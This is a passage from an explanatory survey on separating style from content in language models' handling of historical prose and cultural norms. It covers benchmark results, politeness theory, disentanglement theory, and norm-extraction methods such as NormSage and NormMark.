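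| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 | −1.9 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4, wrong contexts | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 | 91.0 | −3.9 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 6.6 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 4.0 | 23.7 |

The 2025 finding that prompting can't produce period style is out of date. GPT-4o still sounds 79 years too modern here, but GPT-6 Astra, also using only a prompt, is off by about four years. Astra's writing score is still only 71.4, well below the average of 90 for authentic answers. The contrast between style and writing score is more extreme for the fine-tuned GPT-4.1, whose prose is by far the hardest to tell from human writing but scores 18 points below GPT-5.6's.

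Underwood, Qiu and colleagues found that recent models exaggerate the ways old prose departs from modern norms. They make characters in novels say "thee" and "thou" where they shouldn't, and they make women excessively pious.

The second scoring method, likelihood, measures how much probability a model assigns to the authentic answer compared with false ones, without requiring it to write anything. The researchers could apply this method only to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The Brier score is the average squared error of the model's probabilities, so lower is better. The other columns give the percentage of questions on which the model assigned the highest probability to an authentic answer.

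| Model | Fill-in | Writing | Knowledge | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 | 0.1574 |
| Talkie, tuned for chat | 37.4 | 23.8 | 25.1 | 0.1593 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 | 0.1601 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 | 0.1607 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B, base | 12.6 | 8.0 | 37.1 | 0.1623 |
| Talkie's modern twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 | 0.1627 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 | 0.1628 |

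Talkie leads here partly because this test doesn't require it to follow instructions. It can assign a high probability to an authentic clause yet fail to produce one on request, which is why its fill-in scores in the first table are so low. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are better at filling in clauses because they need only one suitable answer and can often identify a bad one. When shown their own poor answers next to authentic ones, they picked the authentic answer 71% to 84% of the time.

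Style also helps Talkie on this measure. Many of the authentic answers are long, so a model trained on modern text assigns their wording a low probability regardless of content. The best evidence that Talkie learned more than a prose style is a comparison with its modern twin, which has the same design and used the same amount of computing power but was trained on web pages. Talkie scores 44.0% on knowledge questions, and the twin scores 34.1%. Many of the answers to those questions are only a few words long, such as "Duke of Anjou", so style can make little difference.

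Likelihood could be the more useful measure for studying norms. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues suggest measuring how the probability of advice from a 1910 conduct book changes with the stated date, country or genre. They consider no current model accurate enough for this. Their own test includes 115 questions about what a fictional character would say. The answers depend partly on the manners of the period, but the published results combine these questions with other writing tasks.

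### One period, opposed perspectives

One question in *Chronologic* is how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to the emergence of Western education in India. The stated context is a 1922 history by the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu. Basu's answer is that the credit belongs to Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his minute on education. One of the false answers comes from an 1882 report by a colonial government commission, which wrote that Macaulay's advocacy "turned the scale" in favour of English.

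Both passages are authentic English prose from the century the test covers. A model could match the style of the time perfectly and still give the government's answer when asked for the nationalist's. Religious questions work the same way, since some answers that are wrong for one denomination are right for another.

The stated context affects what models write. When GPT-5.4 received the right questions with the wrong contexts, its writing score fell from 68.0 to 54.3, while its date fidelity barely changed. A request for "the Victorian view" of marriage or child-rearing therefore leaves out information a model needs, as does a request for "a story for an Indian kid".

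### Whose writing survives

Poibeau (2026), in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, argues that historical language models represent surviving archives, not past minds or populations. He separates claims about texts, claims about a wider discourse and claims about a population, which each need different evidence. Talkie's rule about social calls is reasonable evidence of what some manuals advised. It is weaker evidence of what polite society generally wrote about visiting, and much weaker evidence that people disapproved of a man who called every week.

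Books from Harvard Library's collections make up 97.7% of TypewriterLM's training text, and Luo and colleagues describe the result as "one possible 1913 worldview". Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026) criticises Talkie's developers for using text that was easy to find instead of building a representative collection. When Breen asked 70 copies of Talkie about themselves, most of the answers described a man, often living in London, with an occupation such as physician, journalist or gentleman.

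Underwood, Qiu and colleagues tried to correct for this by searching for writers whom a random sample would mostly miss. They added women's books, the life story of a formerly enslaved man, and works printed in English in Bombay, Madras and Tokyo. They acknowledge that published writing still reflects mostly elite experience. A model can learn about the norms of people who could not write, or whose papers nobody kept, mainly from what others wrote about them.

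Users may not make this allowance. Yakura and colleagues had 121 people talk to Talkie and predict its moral judgements. After the conversations, their average rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. Among people who talked to GPT-5.5 instead, it fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Yakura and colleagues warn that Talkie's answers do not establish what people in 1930 believed.

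## Why style and content are hard to separate

*Chronologic* could score a historical model's style and content separately because its questions came with authentic answers from known sources. Comparisons between living cultures seldom have such answers. Some norms govern wording itself, and two countries' texts usually differ in subject as well as style. Evaluators may also reward good style when they mean to judge content, and the language a text is written in does not reliably indicate its culture.

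### When a norm governs wording

Suppose a manager tells a meeting that sales rose by 15%, and a junior employee knows the figure is 12%. The employee could say "That's wrong, it's 12%" or "I may have an old copy, but mine has 12%". Both replies give the same figure. In a workplace where people consider it rude to contradict a superior openly, the first reply breaks the norm and the second probably doesn't.

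The best-known theory of such choices comes from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, in their 1987 book *Politeness: Some Universals in Language Usage*. They start from face, the public self-image that everyone wants to protect. Positive face is the wish for other people's approval, and negative face is the wish to be free from imposition. Corrections, requests and refusals all threaten face, and the weight of the threat is:

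W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and listener, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how serious an imposition the culture considers the act to be. Suppose each is scored from 1 to 5. Correcting a close colleague might score 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and correcting a distant director 4 + 5 + 2 = 11. In a culture that treats public correction as very serious, R might be 5, which would raise the total for correcting the director to 14.

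The heavier the threat, the more indirect the strategy a speaker will choose. The examples in the table are invented.

| Strategy | What the employee might say |
|---|---|
| Say it baldly | "That's wrong, it's 12%." |
| Show solidarity (positive politeness) | "Great chart! We just need to make that 12%." |
| Show deference (negative politeness) | "Sorry to interrupt, but could it possibly be 12%?" |
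| Hint (off record) | "I think the spreadsheet changed in March." |
| Avoid the act | Nothing |

The last two strategies in the table convey less content than the others. The hint leaves out the correct figure, and silence leaves out the whole correction. A researcher who wanted to vary the politeness of a correction while keeping its content fixed could use only the first three strategies.

In a language with honorifics, which are forms that show respect, a speaker can break a norm through wording alone. In Japanese, "Kyō wa doyōbi da", "Kyō wa doyōbi desu" and "Kyō wa doyōbi de gozaimasu" all mean "Today is Saturday", in rising order of politeness. A student who used the first to a professor would normally be rude, and a test that ignored wording would miss the mistake. The linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto raised such sentences as an objection to Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness, because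 the speaker has to choose a form even when the sentence imposes on nobody.

The same words can have different content when people refuse indirectly. "I'll think about it" can be a promise to consider an invitation or a polite way to decline it, so a literal translation could turn a refusal into a maybe.

### One set of texts, two explanations

Many norms govern acts and not wording, but texts alone may still not show whether two cultures differ in style or in content. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 messages from each of two countries, all turning down a request. In country A, 70% of them contain an apology, and in country B, 40% do. The researcher doesn't know which messages went to bosses and which to friends. These invented figures fit the data equally well:

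| Explanation | Country | Messages to bosses | Apology rate, bosses | Apology rate, friends | Apology rate, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different manners | A | 50% | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Different manners | B | 50% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Different recipients | A | 80% | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Different recipients | B | 20% | 80% | 30% | 40% |

If manners differ, people in country A apologise more to everyone. If only the recipients differ, people in both countries write the same way, but country A's collection contains more messages to bosses. A developer who wrongly assumed different manners would build a model that apologises too much to friends in country A. Recording the recipient of each message would let the developer tell the two cases apart.

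*Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) sets out a common mathematical model of the problem. It treats each item *x* from domain *n* as the output of a function *g*:

*x* = *g*(*c*, *s*⁽ⁿ⁾)

The content *c* is drawn from a distribution shared by all domains, and the style *s*⁽ⁿ⁾ from one specific to domain *n*. This suits the paper's example of handwritten digits in different colours, because any digit can appear in any colour, but it suits cultures less well. If the domains are countries, a shared content distribution means that people in each country write about the same things to the same kinds of recipient. This rules out the "different recipients" explanation by assumption, without checking the data.

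Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the ambiguity is general. A disentangled representation describes each item with a list of numbers in which every underlying factor, such as content or style, has its own place. Unsupervised learning means learning without labels. Their theorem states that, for two or more independent factors *z*, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions *f* such that *f*(*z*) has exactly the same distribution as *z*, yet every component of *f*(*z*) depends on every component of *z*.

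In the simplest case, content *c* and style *s* are independent numbers that each follow a standard bell curve. Two new numbers can be defined from them:

*u* = (*c* + *s*) ÷ √2 and *v* = (*c* − *s*) ÷ √2

Suppose each text has a content score *c* and a style score *s*, which are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero. Their scaled sum, *u* = (*c* + *s*)/√2, and scaled difference, *v* = (*c* − *s*)/√2, are also independent and follow that same curve. A text with *c* = 1 and *s* = 1, for example, has *u* = 1.41 and *v* = 0. Either pair of numbers fully describes each text, but changing *u* alone changes both content and style. An algorithm given only the texts has no basis for choosing *c* and *s* over *u* and *v*. As *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains, even unlimited data would not help.

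The theorem covers arbitrary data, so it doesn't rule out a method succeeding on real data with a helpful structure. The method would also need a built-in preference for the right kind of solution, called an inductive bias. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets, but did not test text. Random starting points and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not identify the good models without labels.

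Researchers can separate style from content by using paired texts or by holding the topic fixed. In paired texts, such as the same refusal written formally and casually, whatever differs within a pair is style. With a fixed topic, researchers compare only similar texts, such as refusals sent to bosses. Both methods require the texts to match in content. If the formal refusal also gives a reason, the pair differs in content too.

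### Attempts to isolate style

Style transfer means rewriting a sentence in another style while keeping its content. Early researchers often tried to remove style without using paired texts. They trained an encoder to turn a sentence into numbers and a discriminator to predict the style from those numbers, while also training the encoder to make the discriminator fail. If the discriminator did no better than chance, they took the numbers to contain only content.

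Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018) showed in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* that this inference was wrong. They trained such a system on reviews, with positive or negative sentiment as the "style". At one setting, the discriminator identified the sentiment correctly 52.8% of the time, barely better than chance. A new classifier with the same design, trained afterwards on the same encoder output, was right 86.1% of the time. The encoder had learned to defeat one discriminator without removing the sentiment information. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) reached the same conclusion about demographic information and warned that the discriminator's score during training "cannot be trusted".

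Subramanian and colleagues built a system that didn't try to separate style from content. It wrote better sentences, but it also changed the content. When turning a man's post into a woman's, it replaced a beard that made someone look like a Viking with hair that made them look like a mermaid. *Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets* (2021) distinguishes styles that can't change without adding or losing details from styles that can't change without altering the meaning. Sentiment is in the second group because changing a review from negative to positive changes its judgement, so it is doubtful whether sentiment should count as style.

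A style representation is a list of numbers that places texts in similar styles close together. A common way to train one is to teach a model to recognise texts by the same author, but the model can then identify someone who always writes about cycling by topic instead of style. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, therefore gave their model a Reddit comment and asked it to pick which of two others was by the same author. The wrong option came from the same conversation as the original comment, which made topic a less useful clue.

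They tested whether the result favoured style over content. Given an informal sentence, for example, the model had to choose between an informal sentence about something else and a formal paraphrase of the original. The language model they started from chose the matching style only 5% of the time. Training raised this to 24% when the other person's comment came from anywhere on the site, 32% when it came from the same forum and 42% when it came from the same conversation. Guessing would score 50%, so even the best version chose matching content more often than matching style. It scored 69% on formality but only 4% on contractions such as "don't". When the researchers grouped texts by this representation, they mostly saw patterns in punctuation, capital letters and line breaks, which have little to do with how people address a superior.

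Progress since then has been modest. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models on 96 datasets. On tests of whether a model ignores content, the 2022 model scored 32.3 out of 100 and the newer StyleDistance scored 44.2. However, StyleDistance's training data included two of the eleven datasets in those tests, and leaving out the overlapping data cut its lead to about two points. The model best at recognising individual authors scored only 10.6, probably because what people write about helps to identify them.

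Multilingual style representations lag further behind. *mStyleDistance* (2025) describes a multilingual model trained on artificial examples of 33 to 40 style features, depending on the language. In its developers' tests, the model separated style from content better than competing models. But in *STEB*'s tests on six European languages, it scored 37.3, against 58.4 for the English StyleDistance. Those tests mainly measured author recognition, and none covered an Asian or African language.

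Another problem with paired texts is that somebody has to decide what counts as the same style. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to write variants of 20,000 news headlines, some with the same content in a new style and some with new content in the same style. The instruction to keep the style mostly preserved grammatical structure, so the system trained on these pairs largely learned to treat that structure as style. Similarly, a system trained on pairs that differed only in honorifics would learn to treat honorifics as style, and would therefore treat a norm about respect as mere wording.

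### When style earns marks for content

Human and automatic evaluators also find it hard to separate style from content when they score a model's answers. In Sahoo and colleagues' study of Indian maths problems, two judge models rated the worst adaptations far higher than Indian raters did. The local words in those adaptations may have led the judge models to give higher scores, although the study didn't isolate the cause.

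Rankings of chatbots often rely on pairwise votes. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into strengths. In 2024 the site introduced style control, which adds measurable features of style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …))

Each θ is a model's strength. Each *x* is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. For length, *x* is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. Each β, estimated from the votes, shows how much voters reward the corresponding feature.

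Suppose model A always writes 600 words, model B writes 200, and A wins 60% of the votes. Then *x* is 400 ÷ 800 = 0.5. A 60% win rate corresponds to a total of 0.41 in the inner brackets. If β for length is 0.8, length accounts for 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 of that total, so the two models are almost equally strong, although A would look clearly better without the adjustment.

The method adjusts only for features someone has chosen to count, so a warm tone or a local idiom can still win votes. It also removes the whole effect of a counted feature. If A's answers won because they were long enough to include a necessary warning, the adjustment takes away credit A deserved. Counting honorifics would likewise remove the reward for addressing a Japanese professor properly.

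*Content vs. Form* (2026) found a large overlap between what content measures and style measures explain about student essay scores. It compares how much of the variation in scores (R²) each set of measures explains alone with how much they explain together. In a made-up example, content alone explains 60%, style alone 50%, and both together 65%. Content then adds only 15 percentage points to what style explains, so the other 45 of its 60 points can also be recovered from style.

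One reason it gives is that subtle ideas often need precise wording, so good content and good style tend to occur together. Another is that it measures content with a numerical representation from a language model, which also picks up grammar and word choice. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) cites evidence of the reverse problem, in which measures of style vary with topic even though they should not.

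### A language is not a culture

Researchers often change the language of a prompt to see how a model behaves for another culture. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether models that handle a language better also match its speakers' values better. They prompted nine models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese to imagine surveying a group of people on a topic and write the replies. GPT-4.1 mini labelled each reply as for, against or neither. Seven replies in favour and one against gave a score of 7/8. The researchers then checked how closely each model's ranking of topics by support matched the ranking in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

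Models with better language skills did not reliably match people's values more closely. Among Google's Gemma models, the more capable ones matched them better in all four languages. Among the OLMo models, from the research institute AI2, this held only in Danish and Dutch. OpenAI's more capable models matched them less well in English and Portuguese and showed no clear change in Danish or Dutch.

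Rystrøm and colleagues also compared how closely each model matched American values with how closely it matched the values of countries where the language is native. All nine models were closer to American values in English and Portuguese, but only one was in Danish and none were in Dutch. Danish and Dutch are each spoken mainly in one country, and the researchers suggest that text in such languages gives a model a more consistent picture of local values.

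These results come from a few older models per family and four European languages. The models also gave less consistent answers than people do. Support for different topics was similar across most of the countries studied, with correlations mostly between 0.7 and 0.95, so a model's answers could match Danish ones fairly well without reflecting much that is specific to Danes. The surveys measure values rather than norms.

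The language of a prompt and the country it names are different signals. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) varied them separately for six image generators. One prompt asked for a teacher and students communicating in a classroom, which a system could draw as a lecture or as a conversation between equals. Switching the prompt from English to Chinese did not reverse any system's overall leaning, such as its preference for equality over hierarchy. Setting the scene in China instead of the United States had a larger effect, but it mostly weakened or strengthened existing leanings. Judge models scored the images and agreed with human reviewers on 84% of decisions in a sample of 60.

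Language affects how chatbots answer. In July 2026 news outlets reported that Claude is warmer in some languages than in others. They drew on Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, a study of 309,815 conversations in 20 languages. Tran (2026), in *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*, dates the conversations to two weeks in May. For each conversation, Claude itself marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, its responses expressed. The researchers reduced these values to four scales and controlled statistically for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed.

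The biggest differences between languages were on the scale from warmth to rigour. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it was more polite and playful and more often praised people's ideas. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Politeness is a matter of style, but challenging an assumption changes what the answer tells the user. Anthropic notes that two people asking about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might form different impressions of the plan's quality.

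Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences or how many are desirable. Some may reflect the conversational norms of each language, and others may come from uneven training data. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* notes that the four scales capture only about 15% of the remaining variation. The conversations were real, so Hindi and Russian speakers may have differed in ways the controls missed.

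Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, avoided that problem by giving eight models the same 600 questions from an English-language advice forum. In one condition, a model answered a translated question in one of 12 other languages, and the researchers translated its answer back into English. In the other, it answered in English while playing a native speaker of that language. One question was about a boyfriend who responds to all criticism with "I didn't mean to". When GPT-5.5 answered in Korean, it suggested explaining the hurt and adding that the aim was to improve the relationship. When it answered in English as a native Korean speaker, it suggested demanding that he take responsibility.

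When the models had to choose one action, they recommended confrontation in 34.1% of cases in ordinary English, 32.3% when playing a native speaker and 28.8% in the other language. The native-speaker personas used more friendly and supportive words, so a count of such words would have favoured them, but GPT-4o, as judge, rated their advice less concrete and less attentive to people's feelings. A second judge model agreed with GPT-4o on the direction of 12 of 13 average differences, though the two models could share a bias.

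Switching to another language therefore changed both the style of the advice and the recommended action. No Koreans rated the answers, so the study doesn't show which version Koreans would prefer. Won and Hu say their results are not evidence about real language communities.

### Crossing style and norm

*Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues, 2026) separates the influence of the question's language from that of the answer's language by varying each while holding the other fixed. The table gives the average length in words of five models' answers.

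| | Answer in English | Answer in Norwegian |
|---|---|---|
| Question in English | 428 | 204 |
| Question in Norwegian | 268 | 345 |

The full table shows that answers were much shorter whenever the question and answer were in different languages. A reader who compared only the all-English and all-Norwegian conversations would see a gap of 83 words and might conclude that Norwegian answers are somewhat shorter. Some Norwegian answers hit a token limit and stopped mid-sentence. The limit probably cut the all-Norwegian answers most, because they averaged 804 tokens, compared with 460 for Norwegian answers to English questions. This would make the pattern look weaker than it is.

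The same design could separate style from norms. Researchers would choose a group, such as Hindi-speaking families in Lucknow, and a few dozen situations, such as a guest declining a host's food. For each situation, local writers would write four replies, one for each combination of style (local or foreign) and advice (following or breaking the local norm). Other local people would check that the advice stayed the same across the two styles. Members of the group would then each read one reply per situation and rate how local it sounds and how much people there would approve of someone who followed its advice.

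Suppose the average approval ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows. These figures are invented.

| | Advice fits the norm | Advice breaks the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Local style | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| Foreign style | 5.6 | 2.0 |

A simple model of the ratings is:

approval = *a* + *bS* + *cN* + *dSN*

*S* is 1 for local style and 0 otherwise, and *N* is 1 for advice that fits the norm and 0 otherwise. In the table, *a* = 2.0, *b* = 1.4, *c* = 3.6 and *d* = −0.8. Following the norm has the largest effect in this example. Local style mainly makes bad advice more acceptable, adding 1.4 points to it but only 0.6 to good advice. Researchers could also have a judge model rate the same replies. If its *b* were much larger than the *b* from people's ratings, that would show that the model overrates style.

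The design works for norms about acts, such as whether to offer food again. It can't work for the student choosing between "da" and "desu", because no reply can use the wrong form and still follow the norm. For such norms, researchers would have to treat the wording as part of the norm and ask people which forms are acceptable, from whom and to whom.

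## Extracting norms from conversations

Testing whether advice fits local norms requires a list of those norms, which is slow to write by hand. Norm extraction means deriving explicit statements of norms from text that mostly implies them. Conversations are a promising source because they show people acting on norms with specific people, such as when addressing a boss or urging a guest to eat, and often show how the other person reacts.

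Conversation is also a difficult source, because speakers seldom state the rule. A host who says "Just a little more" while serving food might be following a norm, breaking one or acting for an unrelated reason. Other people's reactions don't always reveal the rule either. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often punish a breach with silence, avoidance or exclusion, none of which identifies the rule that was broken. Extracting a norm therefore requires adding something that the text leaves out, and a language model may take that from its training rather than from the conversation.

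### How NormSage works

NormSage, which Fung and colleagues posted in 2022, was the first method designed to extract norms from conversations. It uses GPT-3 for every step that requires judgement and writes its norms in English even when the conversation is in Chinese.

The declined-food norm can illustrate each step. In an invented scene, an Indian host offers an American guest samosas, and the guest declines. The host says there are plenty, the guest says he has eaten, and the host says she is giving him two anyway.

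NormSage first cuts a dialogue into chunks of five lines, so this scene is one chunk and the film *Outsourced* would yield about 25.

GPT-3 then generates candidate norms. Its prompt contains the chunk, a description of the data and a question about which norms apply. An enhanced version of the prompt adds structured information, such as each character's culture, which GPT-3 extracts from a Wikipedia plot summary. For *Outsourced*, it labelled Todd Anderson as American and Puro as Indian.

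Next comes a correctness check. GPT-3 sees the candidate norm without the dialogue and answers the question "Is this a correct/acceptable social norm?" The score compares the probabilities of its two possible answers:

correctness = p(yes) ÷ [p(yes) + p(no)]

NormSage drops any norm that scores below 0.7.

The grounding check returns to the dialogue. GPT-3 says whether the chunk entails the norm (someone follows it), contradicts it (someone breaks it) or is irrelevant to it. The score is:

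grounding = [p(entails) + p(contradicts)] ÷ [p(entails) + p(contradicts) + p(irrelevant)]

Here the cutoff is 0.6.

Finally, NormSage removes near-duplicates. An older language model, BERT, turns each norm into a list of numbers, or vector. The cosine similarity of two vectors **a** and **b** is:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| |**b**|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. NormSage discards a new norm if its similarity to a stored one exceeds 0.95.

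The table follows four candidates through the checks. All the probabilities are invented.

| Candidate: "In India, it is polite to…" | Yes / no | Correctness | Entails / contradicts / irrelevant | Grounding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep offering guests food, even if they decline | 0.72 / 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.05 / 0.15 | 0.80 | Keep |
| take a guest's first refusal as final | 0.20 / 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.60 / 0.10 | 0.87 | Drop: incorrect |
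| take off your shoes indoors | 0.76 / 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.08 / 0.04 / 0.68 | 0.15 | Drop: irrelevant |
| insist that guests eat, even if they say no | 0.70 / 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.50 / 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.80 | Drop: similarity of 0.96 to the first |

A norm counts as grounded even when the conversation breaks it, which makes sense because breaches often make norms visible. In a scene from the British sitcom *Citizen Khan*, Mr Khan rants at a property manager who has told him a booking has gone to someone else. NormSage extracted the norm that it is important to listen to others, and labelled the scene as contradicting it.

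However, this also means that a norm and its opposite can both pass the grounding check. In the table, the second candidate has a higher grounding score than the first because the host clearly breaks it. Only the correctness check removes it, and GPT-3 doesn't see the dialogue during that check. The dialogue can therefore supply the topic while GPT-3's training determines which of the two opposite norms is kept.

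A smaller risk is that NormSage, when removing duplicates, could discard a claim about a different culture. For example, "In India, it is polite to keep offering guests food" and the same sentence about America differ by one word, so their similarity could exceed the 0.95 threshold.

### Ratings of the extracted norms

Fung and colleagues applied the method to 1.5 million tokens of conversation. About four-fifths came from Chinese text messages, phone calls and online videos. Most of the rest came from television and film scripts, with small amounts from real negotiations and a documentary about a Chinese-owned factory in Ohio. Scripts about contact between cultures made up only about 8%, but they were the main source of contrasts such as the declined-food pair. These scripts are mostly comedies, which exaggerate such contrasts. Norms drawn from film plots have the same problem.

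Crowd workers rated the norms extracted from 100 English dialogues on a scale from 1 to 5. They also marked the best output or outputs for each dialogue.

| Method | Relevance | Correctness | Insight | Marked as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 prompt | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 25.5% |
| NormSage with checks only | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 51.3% |
| NormSage with checks and added structure | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 70.4% |
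| Closest rule from Social Chemistry 101 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 6.2% |

The checks raised the share marked as best by about 26 percentage points, and the added structure raised it by another 19. To rate correctness, workers judged whether, to the best of their knowledge, people agree that a norm holds, and they did not have to belong to the culture in question. The correctness ratings therefore reflect perceived norms and are weaker evidence than they seem.

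In another test, the researchers used a classifier to find pairs of norms that contradicted each other across two cultures, and chose ten pairs at random for each of four cultural comparisons. They hid the names of the cultures and asked people familiar with both to match them to the norms. People were right 80% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy ranged from 73% for African American and white American norms to 91% for "Western" and "Muslim" ones.

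This shows that the norms were recognisable, but false stereotypes can be too. Someone who has never visited India might still guess which of two hosts is supposed to insist. Fung and colleagues accept that some of the norms may be stereotypical and recommend that experts review them.

The resulting collection holds more than 20,500 norms, but only 1,250 are specific to a culture. Most are general, such as a norm about making the best of a bad situation.

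### When a model approves its own suggestions

NormSage's main weakness is that GPT-3 both proposes the norms and approves them. If its training text often described Indian hosts as insistent, the words "Indian" and "samosas" could be enough to make it propose that norm. It would likely approve the norm for the same reason, regardless of what the host did in the conversation. Adding the characters' cultures to the prompt makes it easier for GPT-3 to rely on such associations.

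Fung and colleagues found a hint of the problem when they tested the correctness check on 100 norms that people had labelled. The chance that a model scored a random correct norm above a random incorrect one was 92.0% for T0pp, which is one-sixteenth the size of GPT-3, and 85.3% for GPT-3. They suggest that GPT-3 may have favoured content and phrasing that it had produced. The evidence is weak, because the two models were almost equally accurate at sorting the norms into correct and incorrect (82% and 81%).

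A larger study, *LLM-Human Pipeline for Cultural Grounding of Conversations* (Pujari and Goldwasser, 2024), used language models to describe the norms in about 23,000 Chinese conversations from television and online chat. Three annotators from the culture judged a sample of 726 descriptions and found 81% relevant to their conversations. Asking the model to check its own output raised the relevant share only to 82.2%, and the model discarded 27% of the relevant descriptions. These figures imply that it also discarded about a third of the irrelevant ones, so self-checking was only slightly better than deleting descriptions at random.

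Another check used several copies of GPT-4o-mini, which wrote criteria from examples and scored each description against them. It raised the relevant share to 88.4% and lost only 9% of the relevant descriptions. The improvement might come from the criteria, the change of model or both. Using a second model can't remove errors that both models learned from the same web pages.

Swapping the cultures in a dialogue would be a more direct test of where a norm comes from. Researchers would write four versions of each scene, varying the host's culture and the host's behaviour separately. They would also change the names, food and setting to match the culture. Suppose they ran the extraction 100 times on each version and counted how often it produced the norm "offer again" for the host's culture. These figures are invented:

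| | Host offers again | Host accepts the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Indian host | 90 | 70 |
| American host | 40 | 20 |

If changing what the host does moved the count by 20 and changing the host's culture moved it by 50, the norm would depend far more on the model's prior associations than on the dialogue. Some dependence on those associations is reasonable, because one host is poor evidence about a country and might be rude. The scenes should therefore include reactions, such as a relative scolding the host for letting a guest go hungry.

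Researchers could also remove the evidence altogether, as Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) did in a control for their benchmark, *LoSoNA*. They wrote group chats in which people follow an unstated local norm, and a second version of each chat without those demonstrations. They then had Gemini 3 Pro reply to the last message of the second version. If the reply followed the norm anyway, they discarded the chat, because a model could pass without learning anything from it.

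### Using earlier turns

NormSage treats each chunk separately, but what someone says often depends on what came before. *NORMMARK* (Moghimifar, Qu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a model that takes this into account. It assigns each segment of a conversation one of eight labels: apology, criticism, greeting, request, persuasion, thanks, taking leave or none.

The model, NormMark, assumes that two hidden variables produce each segment *sᵢ*. The norm label *cᵢ* is discrete, meaning that it takes one of the eight values. The other variable, *zᵢ*, is a list of continuous numbers that captures everything else, such as topic and syntax. Both depend on their values in the previous segment, which makes this a Markov model:

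p(*sᵢ*, *zᵢ*, *cᵢ* | *zᵢ₋₁*, *cᵢ₋₁*) = p(*sᵢ* | *cᵢ*, *zᵢ*) × p(*zᵢ* | *zᵢ₋₁*) × p(*cᵢ* | *cᵢ₋₁*)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the words "I didn't realise" are twice as likely in an apology as in a segment with no norm. After a criticism, the probabilities of the labels "apology" and "none" might be 0.30 and 0.40 before these words are considered. Doubling the first gives 0.60 against 0.40, so "apology" is more likely. After a greeting, the probabilities might be 0.05 and 0.70. Doubling the first gives only 0.10, so "none" is more likely.

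NormMark is weakly supervised, which means that people need to label only some of the segments. For an unlabelled segment, training raises a lower bound on the probability of the text:

log p(*sᵢ* | *cᵢ₋₁*, *zᵢ₋₁*) ≥ E[log p(*sᵢ* | *zᵢ*, *cᵢ*)] − KL_z − KL_c

The model estimates *zᵢ* and *cᵢ* from the text, and E is an average over those estimates. The first term is high when the estimates make the segment easy to reconstruct. The two KL terms measure how far the estimates depart from predictions based on the previous segment. For a labelled segment, the model uses the true label and also learns to predict it.

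The researchers tested NormMark on a dataset of 13,074 segments of Mandarin conversation. The scores below are macro F1 scores out of 100. Macro F1 balances missed labels against false ones and gives each label equal weight.

| Method | 50 labelled sequences | 100 labelled sequences | All training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormMark | 30.72 | 34.43 | 44.20 |
| NormMark without earlier segments | 20.04 | 28.33 | 39.49 |
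| GPT-3, prompted | 33.61 | 33.61 | 33.61 |

Using earlier segments helped at every data size. In a separate test, looking back five segments worked better than fewer or more. GPT-3, which needed no training, did best when labels were scarcest. Moghimifar and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

NormMark assigns labels and doesn't write norms, so it can't invent one. But the label "greeting" indicates only that a norm about greetings is relevant. It doesn't specify how to greet an elder, and NormMark could not have produced the rule about offering food again.

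### Adding a frame

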